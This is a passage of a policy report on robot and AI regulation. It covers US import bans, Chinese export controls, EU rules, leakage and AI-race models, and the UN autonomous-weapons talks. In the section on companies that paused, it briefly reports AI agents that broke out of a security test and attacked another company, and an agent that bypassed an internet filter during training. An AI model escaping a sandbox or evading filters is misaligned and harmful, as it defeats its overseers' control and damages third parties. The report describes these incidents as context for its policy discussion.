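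The ministry says it controls these exports because armies can use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. It promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. Many exports will probably need no application. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*, expects little effect on Unitree's many small, light robot dogs, which the company sells mainly for research and development.

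### One humanoid under both sets of rules

A hypothetical humanoid robot weighs 70 kg, including a 4 kg battery. It walks on two legs, has cameras and Wi-Fi, and comes from a factory in Shenzhen. Its maker wants to start selling it in the United States in January 2027.

It meets every part of the American definition. It weighs 154 lb, 35 times the threshold, and none of the exclusions applies. The FCC can't authorise it unless the Department of War approves it first, and the maker would need a plan to manufacture in the United States.

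The exporter doesn't need a licence for this humanoid under the Chinese rules, although it weighs 66 kg without its battery, which is over the 65 kg threshold. A note in the announcement exempts one-legged and two-legged robots unless they can be joined into a controlled machine, as two walking modules might link up into a four-legged robot. This humanoid can't be joined in that way. The exporter still has to write the robot's actual figures on the customs form because they are close to a threshold, and customs officers can hold the shipment while they question the figures.

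News reports disagree about this exemption. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, described the controls as a curb on two-legged machines, while AP reported that finished humanoids appeared to be broadly exempt. The text of the controls supports AP's account, which is also consistent with UBTech's statement that the controls would have no direct effect on its business.

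If the maker instead asked a German company to build the robot and sent over the design of its hands, the maker would need a licence, because the controls on technology cover all types of legged robot and don't exempt two-legged ones. China therefore restricts the export of finished humanoids less than the export of the knowledge needed to make them. The announcement doesn't explain whether controlled software already installed on an exempt robot needs a separate licence. If it does, the exemption would have very little effect.

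Small changes to the robot alter the result.

| Version of the robot | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| New two-legged model made in Shenzhen | No sale without War Department approval | No licence for the finished robot |
| Same model, authorised by the FCC before 28 July 2026 | Can stay on sale | No licence for the finished robot |
| Four-legged robot of the same weight | No sale without War Department approval | Licence |
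| Two legs with wheels instead of feet | No sale without War Department approval | Probably a licence, though the exemption for two-legged robots might apply |
| Upper body only, bolted to a factory floor | Outside the ban | Outside the thresholds, since it has no legs |
| Assembled in Ohio, with imported parts worth 40% of component cost | Counts as foreign, so no sale without War Department approval | Licence for any controlled software or designs sent from China |

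Neither government would have to find out whether the humanoid could hurt anyone.

### China's rules for robots at home

On 2 December, two days after the export announcement, China's industry ministry proposed the mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Besides requiring robots to identify themselves, it would limit emotional companionship and forbid robots from encouraging users to become dependent on them. According to Global Times, a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance and could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. Makers would have to encrypt biometric data, and all data on a robot would have to be erased before it was scrapped.

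The ministry has only asked for comments on a proposal to develop the standard, so the requirements may change, and no robot has to meet them yet. They would apply to humanoids from development to recycling, so a developer might have to drop a planned feature, such as having a companion robot plead with its owner not to switch it off. The proposal covers how a robot behaves toward its user, but not its strength or speed.

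In 2026, the science ministry addressed research more directly by issuing ethics guidelines for work on humanoids. Guidelines can influence what a university approves, but they have less force than a licensing rule that customs officers enforce.

### European rules on behaviour and safety

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain uses of AI, including in robots. A care robot may not exploit an old person's confusion to change their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An employer may not use a robot to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use a robot dog to identify passers-by from their faces in real time only under strict conditions, for example when searching for a missing person. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

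The EU's AI Act restricts emotional manipulation more narrowly than China's proposed rule does. A companion robot that makes its owner lonelier and more dependent would break the Chinese rule, but it would break the AI Act only if it also used manipulation or exploited a vulnerability, and if doing so caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it places no limit on autonomous weapons. It also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The product-testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can rely on it when trying out a delivery robot in its own laboratory, but not on a public pavement.

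The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to assess a machine's dangers before they sell it, and it adds requirements for machines that move by themselves. For instance, a human supervisor must be able to stop such a machine from a distance. If a robot relies on machine learning for a safety function that can change its own behaviour, such as stopping before it hits somebody, the maker must have an independent body assess it. The regulation doesn't apply to weapons, or to machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories.

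These rules apply equally to robots from Munich and Shenzhen. Of the rules described here that are in force or about to take effect, they are the only ones that address whether a robot is likely to injure the person next to it.

### A state bill against armed robots

A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 came closest to the narrow ban that many roboticists want. It would have forbidden people to make, sell or operate armed robots and drones, with exceptions for the military and its contractors. Boston Dynamics, which is based in the state, supported it. The law would have made part of the company's 2022 pledge binding on its competitors too, at least within Massachusetts. The legislature did not pass the bill in its 2023–24 session.

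The bill avoided the difficulties of the American and Chinese definitions because a gun on a robot is easy to recognise. But one state could do little about weapons attached elsewhere, and the bill's military exception would have exempted the buyers of the most dangerous machines.

### Do any of these rules forbid research?

No measure described here forbids anyone to study how robots walk, see or handle objects.

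| Measure | Stage | Position in December 2026 | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on new foreign mobile robots | Import and sale | In force | Fewer foreign models for laboratories to buy |
| US finding on industrial robots | Import | No tariffs yet | None so far |
| China's controls on legged robots | Export | Start on 29 December | Licences for sharing some technology abroad |
| China's research guidelines | Research | Issued in 2026 | Guidance on ethics |
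| China's ethics standard for humanoids | Development to disposal | Proposal only | None yet, though it could rule out some product features |
| EU AI Act | Sale and use | Prohibited practices in force | Exempts research, but not all real-world tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Sale and first use | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Exempts temporary laboratory machines built for research |
| Massachusetts bill on armed robots | Production, sale and use | Failed in the 2023–24 session | None |

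The American ban still limits which robots researchers can buy. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots for embodied AI work. They can keep using models already authorised, so the ban will hurt their work more as newer models appear. Companies can also import up to 4,000 unauthorised units for research and development, but in July the FCC proposed cutting this to 40 for foreign-produced robots. Forty might be enough for a university laboratory, but a company that wanted a large fleet to collect training data would need more.

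China's controls affect research cooperation across borders. Their exemption for basic research covers only the technology that controls a robot's movement and tasks. A team in Beijing could share with a team in Zurich its basic research on how a robot's leg recovers from a slip. The exemption wouldn't cover their work on a dexterous hand or a navigation method designed for legged robots, however basic the research was.

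The announcement also doesn't explain how the controls apply to published papers or to code on public websites. If officials treated publication as an export, the rule would restrict open research far more than it appears to. Chinese roboticists would have to apply for a licence or keep their work within China.

### Safety, security or trade?

The test a government applies is often better evidence of what it wants than the reason it gives for a restriction. If the aim is to prevent injuries, it makes sense to examine how a robot behaves, whoever made it, as the EU's machinery rules do. The Chinese ethics proposal similarly aims to prevent emotional harm and protect privacy.

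The American ban mixes security and trade aims. The documented flaws support the security case, as does the worry that a foreign supplier could stop deliveries in a crisis. But a company that wants an exemption must also promise to manufacture in the United States, which does not by itself make a robot harder to hack. National Law Review quotes an FCC plan that names robotics among the fields in which the commission wants to "ensure the US wins the strategic competition with China".

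China's motives are also mixed. Thresholds for extreme heat and cold and for satellite communication suit a rule on military equipment. The ministry can also point out that it requires licences for the exports and has not banned them. But the list also includes human-machine interaction technology, where a special military danger is harder to see. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key part. The exemption for finished humanoids suits those companies too. AP attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential, but China's defence industry was already researching military uses for them by September.

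Bloomberg called the Chinese controls "tit-for-tat", because they came four months after the American ban. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees the controls as part of a wider effort by Beijing to gain more control over technologies in which China leads.

The mixture of motives affects how long the restrictions might last. If Washington and Beijing use them partly as bargaining chips, either could relax its rules in return for an unrelated concession, even if the robots had become no safer. Trump's October proclamation openly begins such a negotiation. A government that wanted to limit dangerous robots permanently would need a rule whose purpose still applied after a trade deal.

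## What does a ban achieve when other countries continue?

A national ban applies only in the country that made it, even if it outlasts every trade deal. It would achieve nothing only if other countries made up for everything it stopped. Opponents often conclude that this would happen because the work would move abroad. How much other countries would make up can be worked out partly from arithmetic and evidence, but it also depends on what rival governments decide to do.

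### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that other places make up. Suppose a region does a share s of the world's research towards some goal and stops all of it, and other places then make up a share k of what it stopped. World effort falls by

s × (1 − k)

Take a region that does 30% of the research, and suppose others make up half of what it gives up. World effort falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. (These numbers are only illustrative, like those in the table below.)

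The delay depends on how progress responds to research effort. If progress is proportional to effort, a 15% cut in effort means that a goal ten years away takes 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8 years. But ten laboratories rarely learn ten times as much as one, since they often work on the same idea. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of effort, the same cut slows it by only about 8%, and the goal takes about 10.8 years.

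Here is what happens to the same ten-year goal, with s still at 0.3, as leakage changes.

| Leakage (k) | World effort | Years, if progress is proportional to effort | Years, if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Falls 36% | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| 0 | Falls 30% | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | Falls 15% | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | Falls 3% | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 1.2 | Rises 6% | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Leakage is the increase in other countries' robot development divided by the reduction in the region with the ban. It can be negative if other countries follow the example and cut back too. It can also exceed 1 if rivals see an opening and add more than the region gave up, in which case the ban speeds up robot development overall.

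A 1.8-year delay makes a disaster less likely only if somebody uses the time, for instance to work out how to control the technology. If the work moves to less careful laboratories, a ban could delay the technology and still leave the world worse off.

### What happened to American stem cell research

Nobody has a good estimate of k for robotics. The best-studied comparison comes from biology. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them. The limits, which lasted until 2009, allowed federal funding for work on cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. Privately funded research stayed legal.

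Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have done without the limits. They took 16 core papers on these cells and counted later papers from the United States and elsewhere that cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, because American researchers had also pioneered it in 1998 and the limits did not affect it. If American work on stem cells fell behind the rest of the world while American work on RNA interference did not, the limits were the likely reason.

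American output was 35–40% below the expected level over the whole period. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers caution that uncertainty about what the government would do may have discouraged scientists as much as the policy itself.

The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federal money paid for. Smaller universities could rarely do that. Scientists also turned to partners abroad. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but then showed no further effect, while the number written by Americans alone fell much more.

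A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), counted 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. But only 42 papers appeared in the five years after the first major study of 1998, so the worst years for American scientists barely affect a total that runs to 2010. The two studies are consistent with a sharp fall, followed by a recovery as other money arrived. American states provided $250 million in 2007 alone, though Furman and colleagues note that little of this money had arrived when the recovery began.

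Countries with stricter rules did not recover in the same way. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany and Japan, where law or custom directly constrained embryonic stem cell research. These countries contributed to 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Countries with permissive rules contributed to 54% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 43% of the others. So a ban on the research itself can suppress it at home for years, whereas a limit on one source of funding mostly makes scientists look for another.

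Neither study measured k, which would have required knowing how much of the foreign work would have happened anyway. But there are signs that some of it was a response to reluctance elsewhere. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as a good one to enter because countries such as the United States were hesitant to pursue it.

A limit on government grants would probably do even less in robotics than in stem cell research, because companies and investors pay for much of the work in robotics. A legal ban would bind them too, but it would give robot companies a reason to move to permissive countries, just as bans gave stem cell researchers a reason to find partners there.

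### When rules spread instead

Some restrictions also spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in the case of EU rules, which spread because firms adopt them for all their markets. Few firms want to leave a market as large as the EU, and making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two. Leakage is then negative, because the rule changes products in places where it has no legal force.

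Researchers disagree about how well this works for AI. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread, most likely at large American technology companies with systems that the act classes as high-risk. They also expected other governments to copy some of the rules. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022). He expected the act to influence AI in internationally traded products and on cross-border platforms. But a firm that builds hiring software for employers in one country can leave its other customers' software unchanged. Both studies were written before the act became law, so they are forecasts based on incentives rather than measurements of its effects.

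Robots fall mostly on the favourable side of Engler's distinction, because they are physical goods sold in many countries. A maker that has to fit a remote stop to a mobile robot for Munich will probably fit it to the one for Mexico City too, since removing it would require a second design and more tests. But if Europe bans the sale of a whole kind of robot, the maker can give up its European customers and carry on elsewhere, and it will do so if Europe is a small part of its business.

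A research ban has even less chance of spreading in this way. A company doesn't sell its experiments, so it has no product to standardise, and it can do the forbidden work in a laboratory outside the EU. Other governments might still choose to copy the ban because they found it persuasive, as many did with human cloning.

### What a Western ban would do to humanoids

If the United States, Europe and their allies stopped making humanoid robots, most of the world's production would continue. Chinese firms accounted for 97% of shipments in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times, though other estimates are lower. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a figure from the research firm IDC, but that figure may count robots delivered in China rather than robots made by Chinese firms. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part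 2* (2026) forecasts that China will account for nearly 70% of the year's production.

A halt everywhere except China would therefore affect 3% to about 30% of world output. If Chinese firms replaced half of that output, the world total would fall by 1.5% to about 15%.

They could probably make up more than half. The industry is concentrated in a few large firms that are already expanding. Five Chinese makers shipped 85% of all humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

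Chinese makers also have cheaper parts. Actuators typically account for 40–60% of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to an analysis by the research firm Gavekal, reported by KrASIA. A full set of actuators cost about $22,000 in China in 2025 and $58,000 on average elsewhere, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). If the Chinese set makes up half of a robot's hardware cost, the robot's parts cost $44,000. The same robot with actuators from elsewhere would cost $80,000, about 80% more. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* traces part of China's advantage to electric cars, which use many similar components.

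A customer who lost an American supplier could therefore find a Chinese one and might pay less. The parts that Western makers stopped buying would also become available to their competitors. One American robot company told Nikkei Asia, whose article KrASIA republished, that actuators, batteries and other key components were already scarce.

The US import ban adopted in July has a similar weakness. An analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer did not expect it to materially slow China's humanoid development, because Chinese makers have a large manufacturing base at home and can export to other countries. American researchers may find it harder to adjust than Chinese makers. According to KrASIA, an American trade association reviewed 31 papers on research led by US universities with humanoids or four-legged robots and found that 28 had used robots from Unitree, a Chinese company.

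A country can influence robot development abroad even if it makes few robots itself. Chinese companies that make humanoid robots still rely on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Western limits on supplying these could therefore slow robot development in China. The limits would work as long as China lacked a good substitute, but they would also give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop one.

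For a research ban, s would have to be the West's share of robotics research. None of these figures gives that share, but it is surely larger than 3%. A Western ban on embodied AI research might therefore delay new abilities by more than a production ban would reduce the number of robots. The research ban would also leave the world's main producer to decide what those abilities should be.

### Why rivals race

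The leakage formula treats other countries' response as a fixed number, but governments choose their responses while watching each other. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral halt to work on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced plans to work towards superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment.

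A small example shows when this fear should decide the matter. Two rival states each choose whether to halt or to race. If both halt, nothing changes and each scores 0. Winning the race scores 100, and losing it scores −300. A disaster lowers each state's score by a further C, whoever wins. The probability of a disaster is 0.2 if both race and 0.1 if only one does. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

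If the rival halts, a state that races is sure to win, so it can expect 100 − 0.1C. If C is below 1,000, this is more than the 0 it would get from halting.

Now suppose that the rival races. A state that halts loses for certain and can expect −300 − 0.1C. If it races as well, it can expect

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 − 0.2C = −100 − 0.2C

Racing is better than halting if C is below 2,000 and worse if C is above that. Here are one state's results for three values of C.

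| | C = 500 | C = 1,500 | C = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival halts | 50 | −50 | −150 |
| It halts, the rival races | −350 | −450 | −550 |
| Both race | −200 | −400 | −600 |

At 500, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up with −200, although they could have had 0 if both had halted. A promise to halt won't hold, because each state gains 50 by breaking it while the other keeps it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that a moratorium is impossible usually have something like it in mind.

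At 1,500, if both states have halted, neither wants to resume racing alone. If both are racing, neither wants to stop first, since its payoff would fall from −400 to −450. A joint halt and a race are therefore both stable, and which one the states end up with depends on whether they trust each other. At 2,500, halting is best for each state even if its rival carries on.

The thresholds depend on the other numbers. If the harm from losing were 100 instead of 300, the upper threshold would fall from 2,000 to 1,000, and a state that feared a disaster worse than 1,000 would halt without waiting for its rival. An arrangement that made coming second less harmful could therefore encourage a halt as much as a more frightening account of the danger.

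Each state acts on its own estimate of C, and these estimates may differ. If one state puts C at 2,500 and the other at 500, the first halts and the second races. The first state is worse off than under a joint halt, but by its own estimate it is better off than if both raced, because halting cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1. This is the best case for a lone ban on superintelligence, and it depends on the assumption that one racer is less dangerous than two.

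### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a fuller version of this argument. It describes teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team can gain speed by neglecting safety, and the winner's level of safety determines whether disaster follows. The danger grows if there are more teams, if they are more hostile to one another, or if they know more about each other's progress. Such knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it has to give up to get ahead.

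Their model treats disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. In their model two states each choose to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and they measure everything else against it:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in ability. At 0 the two states are level.
- W is how much the winner gains over the loser. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
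- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, which both states suffer.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is high, even a large lead doesn't guarantee a win.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses improves its chances of winning, but if a racing state wins, disaster follows with probability d, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15%.

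Two thresholds follow for each state. Let q be its chance of losing when both choose the same policy, and let B = d/σ, which measures how much racing helps. A state keeps to a joint pause if

C ≥ (W/d) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − d)W/d) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results.

| | Joint pause becomes stable | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
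|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

In the first row, a joint pause can hold once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anybody who thinks superintelligence might cause human extinction would readily accept that losing control is at least that bad. But a race is also stable until C reaches 8.9, so below that level the states still have to trust each other.

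The result changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader then prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once C is above about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". This is the case in which a lone moratorium makes sense for the state that adopts it, though it does not stop the race.

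The formulas are sound, but they depend on some generous assumptions, the most important of which is about what "pause" means. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A pause is therefore more like slow development with perfect safety than like a ban. In practice, neither state would win the prize while a moratorium lasted, and slow development might still end in disaster.

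The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers' opinions. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume two states, a single decision and a race that ends when somebody wins. They leave out domestic politics and the possibility that the two governments disagree about C. They expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

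The weakest part of their argument is the claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. These show that the subject has become respectable, but not that any government would give up a lead because of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that assumes a high W, which raises both thresholds.

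Rendall and colleagues think a race has three dangers: that the rival wins it, that fear of a shift in power starts a war, and that nobody keeps control of the result. They recommend that the United States improve safety by itself as well as with others. Their most useful point for the case for lone action is that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint would cost less than its critics suppose, and an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. (Dung is also an author of the moratorium paper, so the two arguments are not independent.)

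These models are of little help with armed robots, which mostly endanger the other side. C is therefore close to zero for the state that uses them, which leads that state to race.

### Companies that paused alone

AI companies face a similar choice, though they risk losing customers and investors rather than national power. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It rewrote that policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

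The change fits the models well. A company far ahead can pause and still be first, while one level with its rivals would fall behind and might not make the world any safer. But the new condition removes most of the pledge's value, because the leading companies are often close together, and a pause would matter most in a close race.

OpenAI did pause later that year, more than once. In July some of its AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September another agent bypassed an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would "pause all other training, evaluation,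 and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to agree, so competition does not make every lone pause impossible. But OpenAI had particular reasons to stop: its own systems had already attacked another company, and a further accident could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits and new laws, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's pledge, by contrast, was about dangers that had not yet appeared. A lone pause seems easier to sustain after an accident, when the company would suffer much of the harm from continuing, than before one, when the harm is only predicted and would fall on everybody.

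### What one country can still do

Leakage matters most when the harm can cross borders, which many robot injuries can't. If a city forbids its police to arm robots, its residents are safer from armed police robots even if a factory abroad builds thousands of them. A rule that delivery robots must stop before they hit a child also protects local children even if other countries have no such rule. A government can protect people from harms like these by restricting what is used on its own streets. Such restrictions can't protect anyone from a drone that an enemy launches or a superintelligence that a rival builds.

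A restriction can also gain time, though probably not much. Under the illustrative figures above, a ban in a region that does 30% of the research would gain between ten months and two years. That could be enough to finish a safety test or pass a law. However, a ban can also weaken defence, because a country that stops research on attack drones may lose the engineers who know how to stop them.

A lone ban persuades other countries mainly when the country imposing it gives up something valuable. A country with no humanoid industry gives up nothing by banning humanoids, so others don't have much reason to follow it. If China, which has most of the world's production, barred its firms from arming legged robots, other governments would take more notice. They might still draw the opposite conclusion, as the interviews about stem cells suggest.

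The most immediate benefit of a ban for a large market is bargaining power. Semafor suggests that the American import ban could be a bargaining chip, and China's export licences could be one too. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that officials gave advance notice of the rules to governments that have export control talks with China, and offered to discuss the rules.

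A restriction works in this way only if the other side wants it lifted and believes that it could be. The American ban only partly meets the second condition. A consultant quoted in KrASIA questioned whether Chinese companies have any real route to an exemption or whether the process is only for allies. The leverage will also shrink. American buyers matter to Unitree now, and Nvidia's chips matter to most Chinese humanoid makers, but each year of restrictions gives those companies more reason to find other customers and build other chips. A government that wants limits on dangerous robots in return for lifting its restrictions has a better chance of getting them early.

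## Why have the talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

Autonomous weapons are the only class of robots that states have spent years trying to restrict by international law. Talks at the United Nations began in 2014, and most of the governments involved now want binding rules. But on 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiation in Geneva, the governments extended the talks by two years without deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

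### From a committee of academics to the United Nations

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) traces the first efforts to regulate military AI globally to about 2009, when a group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Larger campaign groups later took up the cause.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked every country to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using robots that could choose whom to kill, until states had agreed on a legal framework. His list began with testing, so basic research could have continued. No major military power adopted the moratorium, but Chesterman thinks the call helped put the subject on the international agenda.

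The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers one type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and states could add one on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met three times between 2014 and 2016, and the parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. The researchers' open letter of 2015 had added some public pressure.

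At the parties' five-yearly review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the parties only let the experts continue their work, with no concrete goal. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the clearer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. This wording suited both sides, since supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft and opponents as a discussion paper.

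The group, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for only 30 days in three years. It adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, ten weeks before the next review conference.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a treaty that would forbid some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to forbid weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. Stop Killer Robots makes nearly the same demand.

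The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had the same structure but narrower prohibitions. It would have forbidden weapons that no army could use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and the use of any weapon whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit. For other weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also recommended that machines be unable to change their mission significantly without a person's involvement, and that people be able to switch them off in time.

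The draft did not ban weapons that target people. The closest it came was a recommendation that states limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which would seem to exclude soldiers but would not be binding. The following examples apply the draft to four invented weapons.

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Legal, within limits | Legal, within limits |
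| Drone that searches five square kilometres of front line for tanks for half an hour | Legal, within limits | Legal, within limits |
| Drone that attacks anyone who carries a rifle | Illegal, because it targets people | Legal only if it can comply with the laws of war |
| Drone that keeps learning in flight and adds new kinds of target | Illegal, because it is unpredictable | Illegal if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects |

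Supporters and opponents of a full ban differ in practice mainly over drones that would target people carrying rifles. A hunter may carry a rifle, and so may a soldier who is trying to surrender, and the law protects both. Tanks are easier to judge because civilians hardly ever drive them. Supporters of a full ban doubt that a machine could reliably tell which people are protected. Opponents could answer, as Ronald Arkin has argued, that a robot can take the risk of holding its fire.

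The final text of September 2026 was weaker than the draft. States gave their views at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil complained that the group had diluted the prohibitions and dropped the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The text had also lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute. France thought the text kept the two-part approach, but Cuba regretted its loss. Even so, nearly every supporter of a treaty accepted the text as a basis for negotiation.

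### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

States argued for years about how to define an autonomous weapon. At a session in September 2025, delegations spent Thursday on a revised section of the text and Friday on new Red Cross wording for the weapons' critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The December draft described a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks.

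A year later they had agreed on a "working characterization". In a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day, In den Bosch explains that the group understood it to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered, but not adopted, definitions based on a weapon's intended purpose or main function. A maker therefore couldn't escape the definition by selling a self-targeting drone as a piloted one.

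In den Bosch also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a category of targets whose members the machine identifies for itself. If an officer marks four tanks on a photograph and fires missiles that can attack only those four, the missiles fall outside the definition. The definition does cover a drone that can search a valley for anything that looks like a tank, apparently even when its operator picks the target by hand.

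This broad definition covers some weapons that navies have used for decades. States could probably accept it only because fitting the definition has no legal consequence by itself. If they later attach prohibitions to it, they may well reopen the argument over the definition.

### How much human control?

Almost everyone at the Geneva talks agrees that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, which is easy to agree on because "control" can mean many things. A soldier might approve each strike, or a commander might set the area and hours in advance and let the machines find and attack targets within them. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports debate over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, and the final text instead refers to "control and human judgment".

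The new wording did not end the disagreement over human control. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Italy said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. On the experts' last day, Turkey, a large exporter of drones, said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. France's list of unsettled topics included limits on how far a system may change its own mission. Without such limits, a machine could carry out a mission that its commander had not approved.

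### Is existing law enough?

No state in these talks disputes that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia sees no convincing argument for adding to these rules and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. Turkey said the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding agreement.

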